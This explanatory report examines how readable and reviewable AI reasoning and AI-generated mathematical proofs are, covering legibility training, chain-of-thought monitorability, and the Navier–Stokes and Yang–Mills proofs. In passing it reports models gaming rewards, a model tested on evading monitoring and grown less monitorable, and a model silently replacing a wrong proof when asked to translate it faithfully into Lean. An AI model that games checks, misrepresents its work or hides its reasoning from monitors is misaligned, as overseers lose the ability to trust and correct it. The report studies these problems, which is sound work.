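Yu and colleagues suspected that on many puzzles the model did not need its written reasoning, so they trained another copy to answer immediately. On puzzles where the reasoning had ended up both insufficient and unimportant to the answer, this copy did about as well as the one that reasoned. Where the reasoning had remained sufficient or important, the copy that reasoned did better by an average of 18 percentage points. Some of the text may therefore have been unreadable because the model did not use it to find its answer, in which case reading it would not have shown how the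 model did so.

The researchers found two ways to make the model's reasoning sufficient more often. On eight puzzle types where the reasoning had collapsed, they showed the model 64 worked explanations from a stronger model before the usual training. About 65% of its reasoning was then sufficient, compared with under 10% without the examples, and accuracy was also higher. The second method was to add a reward for sufficient reasoning, which improved sufficiency and left accuracy about the same. Because a model could cheat on that reward by copying the question into its reasoning, they also used a stricter measure that removed paraphrases of the question, and sufficiency still improved.

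*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests how useful a strong model's reasoning is to a weaker one by measuring how much the weaker model's accuracy improves as it receives longer opening portions of that reasoning. The paper covers 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models on mathematics, science and law-school admission questions. The leading open models did relatively poorly on this test and on measures of repetition and wasted steps, which suggests that the models that solve the most problems don't necessarily explain them best. However, the comparison can't isolate the cause, because the models differ in much more than how hard their developers optimized them.

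Kim and Lee tested whether the legibility tax is avoidable. The original experiment used the same text to work out the answer and to explain it, and Kirchner and colleagues had suggested that separating these jobs might reduce the loss of accuracy. Kim and Lee first trained a solver for correctness alone. They then trained a second model, a translator, to rewrite each solution so that a weak verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's answer. On grade-school problems, the solver got 57.0% right, the translations 56.9%, and Kim and Lee's version of the original method 22.3%.

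That nearly eliminates the loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that people could judge the translations. Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people, and they used much smaller models than the original experiment did. They also note that their version of the original method gave the model no room to reason before writing its proof, which may account for some of its poor score. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, so it also writes up the 43% of answers that are wrong. Its output helps a reviewer only if translation makes those mistakes easier to see.

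The finding that rewarding correct answers does not by itself guarantee readable reasoning has held up. The tax looks much less fixed than it did in 2024. The evidence about human readers has become weaker, though, because these three studies used models as the readers. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) did study people in *Plausibility as Failure*, and report that evaluators relied more on surface cues as chatbot tasks became denser. But they changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds, so density may not have been the cause.

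### Monitoring the reasoning of current models

Developers also read a model's chain of thought to catch misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Monitorability is how well a person or another model can do this from the written reasoning. It differs from the legibility of a solution. A mathematician can check a clear proof without knowing how the model found it, and a model can reason clearly before writing impenetrable code. But models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are exploiting a loophole, and a reviewer who can't read the reasoning loses that clue.

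In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially less monitorable than earlier models, according to the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI says its concerns about evasion rest largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Overall, it found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. The drop in monitorability suggests that one source of evidence about the model has become less reliable, but it doesn't show that people find Astra's finished solutions harder to judge.

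Developers have some control over this too. Fortune (2026) reports that safety researchers were concerned about Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same network layers repeatedly. They feared that other companies would take the design further, until models did all their reasoning in a form no person could read, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organization AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. A standard could help if companies are choosing between similarly capable designs, but it would be harder to maintain if the less readable design were much better.

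### What a 45-second verdict can show

The human experiments gave reviewers very little time. Under a fixed time limit, reviewers make more mistakes on solutions that need more reading. With a whole afternoon, a reviewer might take longer on the same solutions and make no mistakes. The higher error rates are therefore evidence that the solutions take longer to review, and they probably exaggerate how often errors would get past someone free to keep reading. Extra time does not always prevent missed errors. The Kepler referees had years and still missed some, but they were reading something far longer than a word problem.

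Using lay reviewers probably also exaggerates the effect. A math teacher would have recognized more of the standard mistakes in the grade-school solutions, and a professional tester would have written harder tests for the programs. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary their reviewers' skill. Better tools might help reviewers too. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's criticisms. Neither 2024 experiment gave its reviewers that kind of help, so both measured something closer to the most basic form of output review than to the best available one.

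Easy problems could bias the results in the other direction. Someone who can't follow a solution to the question about Shawna's father can multiply 3 by 3 by 5 and compare the answer, even without scratch paper. A reviewer checking a hard theorem or a large program has no such shortcut and must rely on the solution. The experiments may therefore understate how much a poor explanation matters when the reviewer can't solve the problem alone.

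The success of legibility training shows that some illegibility comes from the choice of training objective. Rewarding only correct answers sometimes produces unreadable ones, and an extra reward or a separate translator can make them more readable, with a tradeoff that later methods have reduced. But all of these methods rely on problems with known answers during training. If nobody can tell which solutions are right, as when a specification misses part of what its author wanted, the verifier would learn to recognize the wrong thing.

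Grade-school problems also have short solutions that an ordinary reader can follow, so there was always a readable solution for training to find. A theorem whose proof needs thousands of irreducible cases may have no readable proof. A separate explanation is even less useful for code, because the computer runs the original program, and a reviewer who reads only the explanation has to trust that it matches the program.

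## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the 722 manuscripts

The grade-school experiments used problems with known answers and short solutions. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a problem that had been open for about 90 years, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to predict how air and water flow. The solution addresses a question for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars since 2000.

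OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search. The company began on 1 September, after hearing rumors that someone else had solved two of the institute's prize problems. It divided agents running on an unreleased model into groups, gave the groups different versions of the problem and passed useful ideas between them. The successful group, with about 10,000 agents working at once, sent 2.7 million messages and reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then took 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version. The written proof is 166 pages long. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* estimates that the computing cost $6–10 million.

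Two weeks after publication, few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong, but those NPR spoke to had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said "the paper is not written for humans" and complained that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. Mathematicians believed the result because Lean had accepted it. In early November, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that mathematicians were still trying to follow the proof's reasoning.

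OpenAI found and formalized the proof in 105 hours, and the mathematicians reading it had not finished after seven weeks. Calendar time exaggerates the difference in effort, because 10,000 agents working for 88 hours would put in 880,000 agent-hours, and the mathematicians had other work to do. But OpenAI could add agents by paying for more computing, while only a few people are specialized enough to read a paper like this one.

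### The question OpenAI answered

For a fluid of constant density, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is an external force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of the moving fluid. On the right, viscosity smooths out the motion, while differences in pressure and the external force push the fluid. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call a blow-up.

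Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official problem statement, which offers four options. Leaving out technical conditions, two of them are:

- **Option A.** With no external force, every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever.
- **Option C.** For some smooth starting flow and some smooth force, no smooth solution lasts forever.

Options B and D are the corresponding claims about flows that are periodic in space. Proving any one of the four is enough. OpenAI proved C and D with a vortex that shrinks, stretches and spins ever faster, while the force on it stays smooth.

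A and C could both be true, because only C allows a force. OpenAI's fluid starts at rest, so it would never move without the force. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts have the unforced question in mind when they think about the problem. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told him that the Clay problem is settled but the main problem about the equations is not. Three other mathematicians have since posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot be extended to the unforced case. Howlett concludes that the model, in a sense, "found and exploited a loophole in the framing of the question".

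Other specialists see nothing wrong with the force. Diego Córdoba points out that every known fluid is subject to some external force. He and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the strategy that OpenAI's proof relies on, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. By 2023 they had used it to produce a blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but their force was too irregular to meet the prize's conditions. Fefferman told Quanta that he was thrilled the problem was solved. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of doubt about whether a forced blow-up qualifies. That inference seems weak, since option C explicitly allows a force. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports the Clay Institute's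 position that the problem is "apparently" solved and that the proof still needs examination.

Whether this satisfies the specification in an unintended way therefore depends on whose intention counts. The specification's author welcomed the solution, but many people who cared about the problem wanted something else. Crediting the model with finding the loophole is also misleading, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been working on the forced version for years, and OpenAI assigned some groups of agents to options C and D.

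Reviewers noticed the force quickly because it appears in the statement of the theorem, so nobody had to read 166 pages to find it. This fits the defense that review takes little effort. Judging how much the force mattered was harder. Although the specification had been public for 26 years, it took a new theorem to show that this route could not lead to the unforced problem. An auditor in 2000 could see that option C allowed a force, but could not have known how much easier the force would make it to find a blow-up.

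### A correct translation of a wrong proof

Since Lean accepted the theorem, it is tempting to assume that the paper is correct too. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show why that doesn't follow. They begin with the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they wrote a deliberately wrong proof of it. Their proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are non-negative. At x = 0, the polynomial is 1 but this product is −1, so the factorization is wrong, and the first factor is negative there as well.

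When asked to translate the wrong proof into Lean without changing the argument, GPT-6 Astra returned a proof that used the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation could easily conclude that the original argument was sound.

Lean worked as it should. In this kind of translation, the model starts with a formal statement of the theorem and, using the written proof as a guide, drafts a formal proof and revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean tests only whether the formal proof establishes the statement, so the model succeeds equally well by translating the written argument, repairing it or replacing it. If the written proof is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it. For anyone who wanted to know whether the paper was right, a formal proof that departs from it satisfies the check in an unintended way.

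Bastounis and colleagues found two such departures in the Navier–Stokes work. One is in a lemma about functions on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. Let N be the operation that takes the weighted sum of derivatives (√2 − 1)∂/∂y₁ + ∂/∂y₂, and let N⁻¹F be the function with average zero that N turns into F. The lemma limits how large the derivatives of N⁻¹F can be. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches. The two versions are:

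- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that may depend on m. The paper's version needs four more derivatives of F than it controls in N⁻¹F, and the Lean version needs five more.

These numbers come from splitting F into waves of different frequencies k. Undoing N can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|, while each extra controlled derivative of F shrinks the bound on that wave by about the same factor. The paper uses four extra derivatives. One offsets the effect of undoing N, and the other three give a bound of about |k|⁻³ on each wave. The number of waves with frequency close to r grows in proportion to r, so together they contribute about r × r⁻³ = r⁻², and the sum over all frequencies is finite. The Lean proof uses a sum with |k|⁻⁴ instead, so it needs a fifth derivative.

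The Lean estimate is weaker because it assumes more about F to reach the same conclusion. It was evidently strong enough for the Lean proof of the whole theorem, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's four-derivative version elsewhere can't rely on the Lean estimate and would have to check the paper's argument.

The second departure is in the part of the proof that rules out other solutions. Option C requires that no smooth solution lasts, so it isn't enough to find one flow that blows up. The proof must also show that no other flow has the same start and the same force. It supposes that there are two such flows, calls the difference between their velocities w, and tries to show that w is zero. One step looks at a ball of radius R and limits an integral that involves the pressure near its edge. Writing B for a measure of how large w is around the ball and A for a measure of how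 sharply it varies, the limits are:

- Paper: (C/R) × [(B + 1)√B + B^(3/4)/R^(3/4)]
- Lean: C × [(√B + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + B^(3/4)/R^(7/4)]

The last terms agree once you multiply out the brackets, but the other terms don't. Only Lean's bound depends on A. The paper has an inequality that bounds B in terms of A, but deriving the paper's result from Lean's would require a bound on A in terms of B.

The arguments also differ. The paper cites a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof uses an easier property of the same operation and compensates with an estimate that involves the derivative of w, which introduces A.

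These mismatches mean that the Lean file doesn't certify the paper, but the theorem could still be true and the paper free of mistakes. Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI replies that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That is a reasonable defense of the theorem, but if OpenAI is right, the proof that people are trying to read hasn't been checked by machine.

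Differences like these can also arise when people do the formalization. Flyspeck doesn't certify the 1998 text that the Kepler referees read, because the team worked from Hales's later rewrite. But Hales wrote the rewrite for people to read.

Bastounis and colleagues say that comparing the two proofs by hand for mismatches is delicate and highly time-consuming. GPT-6 Astra identified each mismatch in a little over three minutes, but they had told it which lemma or bound to examine. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. No translator can therefore be right about every possible text, but one could still be right about nearly all the papers that people actually write.

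### Ten results and a lost overbar

A month before the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a smaller and easier-to-read set of results on subjects such as sphere packing, group theory and quantum games. An internal version of Astra found the arguments using about $2,000 of computing. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalized each argument in Lean.

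Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of these results. None reports a confirmed, substantive error in a main result. But the assessments vary in depth, and three of the ten chapters had only one assessment each. One report on the sphere-packing chapter recalculated its central constant, about 0.6044, without working through all the estimates behind it. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish "no error found" from "fully verified".

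The distinction matters most for the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which concerns the largest possible volume of certain convex shapes. One reviewer recommended minor revisions, and another recommended major ones because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to check independently. Neither found an error. All ten main results had Lean certificates by then, so the second reviewer was questioning whether readers could follow the written argument, which a Lean certificate doesn't show.

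One objection in the record was wrong because of a text-extraction error. The chapter on quantum games contains a condition on the average probability of *losing* a round, given certain earlier wins. If Wᵢ means winning round i, Wᵢ with an overbar means losing it. A program that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the overbar, so an early audit read the condition as one about winning. The auditors objected that the argument had its signs the wrong way round, which was plausible for the altered formula, but they withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

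This error made a sound argument look faulty. Reviewers spent time raising the objection, tracing the cause and correcting the record, and that work is part of the effort of review. Software makes a long technical paper faster to read, but the reader then has to check that the software has preserved every symbol.

Experts also looked for problems that Lean can't detect. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that an argument in the sphere-packing proof was presented as original but came from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator. The group theory result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI initially announced that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade, and later changed the wording. A wrong claim of originality doesn't affect whether a theorem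 is true, but mathematicians expect reviewers to catch it.

Some of the strongest evidence came from people who did new mathematics instead of reviewing the old proofs. One of OpenAI's August results concerns the closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a grid nearest to a given location. It shows that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee an answer within a factor of n^(1/400) of the best one in n dimensions. Song then proved a similar result for factors close to n^(1/8). If the definitions and assumptions match, Song's theorem implies OpenAI's, so a reader who trusts the new proof doesn't need the original. Sienicki and Sienicki note that several of the follow-up papers also used AI, so they are independent of OpenAI's project but not of AI.

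### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of related problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation that posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. An expert who spent one week on each of the 372 groups would need more than seven years to review them all.

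Lean reduces the work of review only for results that have a formal version. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have one. That fits Information Age's (2026) figure of 300, if each manuscript has one main result. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

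OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. A sign error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which relays Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. OpenAI says an internal audit found the problem, although Infobae credits outside experts.

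These 17 manuscripts, about 2% of the total, are only the ones whose problems were found almost immediately. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the majority that have no formal version.

The withdrawals also make the error rate harder to estimate from a random sample. One sign error spoiled three manuscripts, so errors can cluster, which makes an estimate from a sample of a given size less precise. Sampling whole groups of related manuscripts would be better.

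Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. This would help reviewers, who need to know how many problems the model tried before they can judge how far to trust an unchecked result. Suppose, for illustration, that the model mistakes one failure in a hundred for a success. With more than 3,600 failures, about 36 false proofs would end up among the 372 groups, or roughly one in ten. If the model had instead tried only 400 problems and solved 372, there would be almost none.

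Experts found many of the manuscripts hard to read. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems. He told her it would have gone "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

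Even choosing what to read took effort. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the roughly 40-page list of abstracts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his specialty. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof.

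Several mathematicians suspect that the model also chose some of the questions, because they are very specific or go against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's inquiry about this. If they are right, these results lack the long-settled question that made the Kepler conjecture easy to audit. When a model writes both the question and the answer, a reader has to work out what the statement means and whether it matters.

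### Was it only bad writing?

Defenders of review can reply that these papers are hard to read mainly because OpenAI published them in a hurry, rather than because a stronger optimizer produced them. Good evidence supports this. OpenAI finished the Lean check of the Navier–Stokes proof on 6 September and announced the result two days later. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticizing the company for leaving no time to write the work up properly or cite earlier research. Gómez-Serrano thinks the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

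Models other than OpenAI's strongest also produced badly written proofs. At the same time, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were using several AI models to produce a blow-up in the Euler equations with a smooth force. Buckmaster calls the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read. They planned a more elegant version but published early after news of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologized for one of their three papers, calling it AI slop.

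The August results also support the reply. People helped to write those manuscripts, and within days experts had traced the main ideas to earlier papers. Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, who co-authored one of those papers, called the group-theory result "creative and at the same time elementary". But comparing the August results with the Navier–Stokes proof is not a fair test, because that proof is much longer (166 pages, against an average of nearly 25) and came from a more capable model working on a harder problem. Nobody has yet compared proofs of the same theorem by a weaker and a stronger model, with the same time allowed for writing them up.

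Little suggests that the Navier–Stokes proof is beyond human understanding. The strategy came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who combine infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow into one that blows up, so a specialist who knows it has somewhere to start. The difficulty is working out which of the 166 pages matter, and a good author could help with that. Human papers can have this problem too. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Buzzard says that some papers have 20 authors, none of whom understands the whole paper.

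These cases are weak evidence that stronger optimizers find proofs that are inherently harder to read, but better evidence that reviewing their proofs takes more work, because greater strength and bad writing are connected in practice. A person who proves a theorem usually has to understand it first, and can then explain it to others. OpenAI's agents produced a proof that no person had understood, so readers had to work it out themselves. The same model can do this hundreds of times in a month, but the number of people who can explain the results has not grown comparably.

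Reviewers also can't rely on bad writing as a sign of bad mathematics anymore. Terence Tao of UCLA told Live Science earlier in 2026 that bad mathematicians used to be bad writers too, and that AI "has broken that signal". He was worried about wrong proofs that look convincing. The autumn's papers include the opposite case, a badly written proof of a theorem that Lean accepts. Editors don't have time to read every paper that looks like slop, but if they reject them all, they will now reject some correct theorems.

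OpenAI promises better explanations and citations in future releases, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The company has already had people edit one of the October papers, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it more readable. Doing the same for hundreds of papers would take a lot of expert time. A model could rewrite them much more cheaply, but someone would then have to confirm that each new explanation matches the proof that Lean accepted.

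## The Yang–Mills proof: five physicists check what was proved

On 26 October 2026, seven weeks after it published the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the mathematical existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside atoms. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and the Lean version has about a million lines. Five outside physicists examined the result before OpenAI's critics could see any of it. They relied on Lean to check the proof and concentrated on what the formal statement means. This is the clearest real case of a specification audit replacing output review. It was harder than auditing Flyspeck's statement because mathematicians had never agreed on how to define the theory whose existence was to be proved.

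### What "exists" means

Yang–Mills theory generalizes Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Its classical equations, which leave out quantum mechanics, have a clear meaning, but describing the forces inside atoms requires a quantum version. Physicists calculate with that version by approximation, "without really understanding what these objects are", as Chatterjee writes in *Yang–Mills for mathematicians*. Experiments still confirm their predictions very precisely. In *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official text of the prize problem, Jaffe and Witten acknowledge that mathematicians had no complete example of such a theory in four dimensions (three of space and one of time) and no precise definition of one.

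One way to make the theory concrete, which Witten (2008) also uses in *The Problem of Gauge Theory*, is to replace space and time with a grid. Suppose the grid points are a distance a apart in a box of side L. Each link between neighbouring points carries a matrix that represents the field there. A grid with ten points along each side has 10,000 points and about 40,000 links, so there are about 40,000 matrices. The average value of a measurable quantity O is then an ordinary, though enormous, integral over all of them:

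average of O = ∫ O e^(−S) / ∫ e^(−S)

The action, S, is a number that depends on how the matrices are arranged, and arrangements with a smaller S count for more. Nobody doubts that this average exists. But as far as anyone knows, space isn't a grid in a box, so mathematicians want to know what happens as the grid spacing a shrinks to zero and the box size L grows without limit. Halving a in the same box multiplies the number of links by 16, and the interaction strength has to be readjusted each time. Roughly, the theory exists if the averages approach definite values and those values describe something that behaves as a quantum version of Yang–Mills theory should.

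Jaffe and Witten's problem text asks for several things, each of which rules out a different kind of impostor:

| Requirement | What would fail it |
| --- | --- |
| The theory covers unlimited space and time | A theory that works only in a finite box |
| It obeys the general axioms of quantum field theory, such as that energy is never negative | Limiting values that don't describe a quantum system |
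| It is non-trivial | A free theory, whose particles pass through one another without interacting |
| It matches textbook Yang–Mills calculations at short distances | An interacting theory of some other kind |
| It has a mass gap | A theory with excitations of arbitrarily small energy |

A mass gap is a positive number Δ such that every state other than the vacuum has an energy of at least Δ. Physicists need it to explain why the strong nuclear force has such a short range. Computer simulations and experiments suggest there is a gap, but OpenAI did not claim to have proved it. Its claim concerned the existence half of the problem. The fourth requirement therefore matters most to an auditor, because a proof could construct a valid quantum field theory that isn't Yang–Mills theory.

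### The announcement and the committee

OpenAI's announcement was much broader than this. It claimed a rigorous existence proof for several theories, including quantum chromodynamics (QCD), which adds quarks to Yang–Mills theory, and "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of the known particles. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara, describes the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory as a subproblem of that larger result. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, quotes OpenAI's dates in his blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. The model produced the written Yang–Mills proof on 9 September and the QCD proof on 18 September, and OpenAI finished the Lean version of the Yang–Mills proof on 16 October.

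OpenAI calls its manuscripts "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and says it asked outside experts to act as shepherds, who would organize groups to understand the results. It published the output for two other results that day, on geometry and on the limits of algorithms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, the company left the shepherds to release the physics material and credit the earlier research that the model had drawn on.

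Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* names the five physicists: David Gross (who leads the committee), Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. They were well placed to judge a problem statement. Jaffe had co-written the official one, Gross had helped discover why Yang–Mills calculations become reliable at short distances, and Douglas had reviewed progress on the problem in his *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem* (2004). But OpenAI had convened the committee itself, and someone in the discussion under Woit's post complained that only Jaffe was an expert in constructing quantum field theories rigorously.

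Mint reports that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, the other author of the problem text, told Mint that he saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's program except that it was very complicated, and that with "ten Balabans" it would have been finished by the 1990s. If he is right, the model mainly supplied labor. Because the techniques are known, a specialist in them should have somewhere to start reading, but there are few such specialists and the text is more than a thousand pages long.

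### Two weeks on the definitions

Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported their progress in a series of statements, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. By 3 November they were comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They were also comparing the formal version with the informal treatment, because others had found mismatches between the two in the Navier–Stokes work. On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and released the Lean code. It withheld the written proof, which the members "do not claim to fully understand", as quoted in Mint.

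Most of a million lines of Lean doesn't affect what the theorem means, but the part that does can still be long. Xena gives an example from another field, a formal proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The file that contains the statement imports more than 250,000 lines, and about 5,600 of them hold definitions that a reader has to understand correctly. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another prize problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's shared library, because the library lacks the concepts that the statement needs and somebody had to define them. An auditor of either statement has far more to check than the single inequality left to readers of Flyspeck.

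In their 25 November statement on the Yang–Mills audit, Douglas and colleagues call OpenAI's original formal theorem "a bit too weak", because proving it would not show that the model had built Yang–Mills theory in particular. The committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed.

A simpler claim shows how a theorem can be too weak even when the object behind it is fine. Suppose someone claims to have found a prime number above 100, and their proof is a theorem that some number above 100 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The theorem is true, but 119, which is 7 × 17, also satisfies it. If the number they found was 101, they did find a prime, and only the theorem was too weak. An auditor can add 7 to the list of divisors, which rules out 119 but not 101, and ask for a new proof.

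The same thing happens when a theorem is only that some object has certain properties. It guarantees nothing else about the object, however carefully the prover built it. To add another property, the prover has to show that the same object has it too. Lean can check the new proof as easily as the old one, but the hard step is thinking of the missing property.

*Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a separate project, contains a formal statement of Yang–Mills existence that a two-dimensional toy model can satisfy. In the real theory, the curvature F comes from the field A by the formula F = dA + A∧A. The Lean version stores the field and the curvature separately and doesn't require them to satisfy this formula. It also includes a group meant to represent the symmetries of space and time, but that could be any group, and nothing connects it to the energy of the system. A reader who went by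 the names alone would see a gauge field, a symmetry group and an energy operator, and might conclude that nothing was missing.

The committee had no agreed definition of Yang–Mills theory to test against. Someone looking for primes can use the definition of a prime to see that the list of divisors is still incomplete after 7 is added, because it lets through 121, which is 11 × 11. A commenter on Woit's post points out that a construction might turn out to be a free theory in a complicated form, and says he has seen no standard list of checks that would convince people they had Yang–Mills theory. He wonders whether such a list might include the behaviour of Wilson loops, which measure the field around closed paths. The committee's tests are therefore only as good as its members' judgment about what makes a theory Yang–Mills theory. That judgment isn't mechanical, though they are probably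 as good a group as any to make it.

According to HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, Vishnu Jejjala of Wits University in Johannesburg said the result shows what language models can do when the target is fixed and someone has written down clear criteria. That is right about the proof as a whole, but the criteria still needed work after the model had finished.

### How much work the audit took

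The committee reached its verdict 15 days after OpenAI's announcement. Five people working full time would have put in about 60 working days between them, and these five probably did less, since they presumably had other work. But they may have seen the material earlier, because OpenAI had finished the Lean version ten days before the announcement. Even a generous estimate is far below the four years that the Kepler referees spent on a much shorter proof.

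The time also had little to do with the proof's length. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops Lean, declared "full confidence" in it the next day. That proof is about 17 times as long as the Yang–Mills one, but its statement used a definition already in Lean's library, so nobody had to invent tests for it. The comparison is rough because the physicists were also comparing the formal version with an informal one. Still, it suggests that auditing a specification is slow when the specification is new or disputed, and that a longer proof adds mostly machine time.

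The audit left other questions open. Douglas and colleagues found that the submission doesn't properly credit the earlier work the construction builds on, a fault that Lean can't detect. Many physicists also want to know why a result is true, and HeadTopics sums up Jejjala's view of the proof as "certainty without clarity". Witten called it a "very important milestone" but told Mint that it was unlikely to change how physicists work.

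### Does this kind of existence count?

Woit mainly objects to OpenAI's claim to have solved the existence half of the official problem. He calls the claim extremely misleading because, he says, OpenAI's proof is exactly the kind of existence proof that Jaffe and Witten exclude in a footnote.

The excluded kind relies on compactness. Any infinite sequence of numbers within fixed bounds has a subsequence that converges, even if the whole sequence doesn't. For example, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on never converges, but every other term gives a limit of 1, and the remaining terms give −1. The same idea works on the grid. If the averages stay within bounds as the grid gets finer and the box gets bigger, then some sequence of grids and boxes has averages that converge. This proves that a limit exists but gives little information about it, and a different sequence might lead to a different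 limit.

In a footnote, Jaffe and Witten rule out compactness alone as a solution to the existence half. But they make an exception for a proof that also uses other methods to establish properties of the limit, "such as the existence of a mass gap and ...". Woit argues that the exception doesn't apply because OpenAI hasn't proved the mass gap or anything comparable. HeadTopics reports that the paper accompanying the proof acknowledges that it establishes neither the mass gap nor the uniqueness of the infinite-volume limit. The lack of a uniqueness result is consistent with Woit's description of the method.

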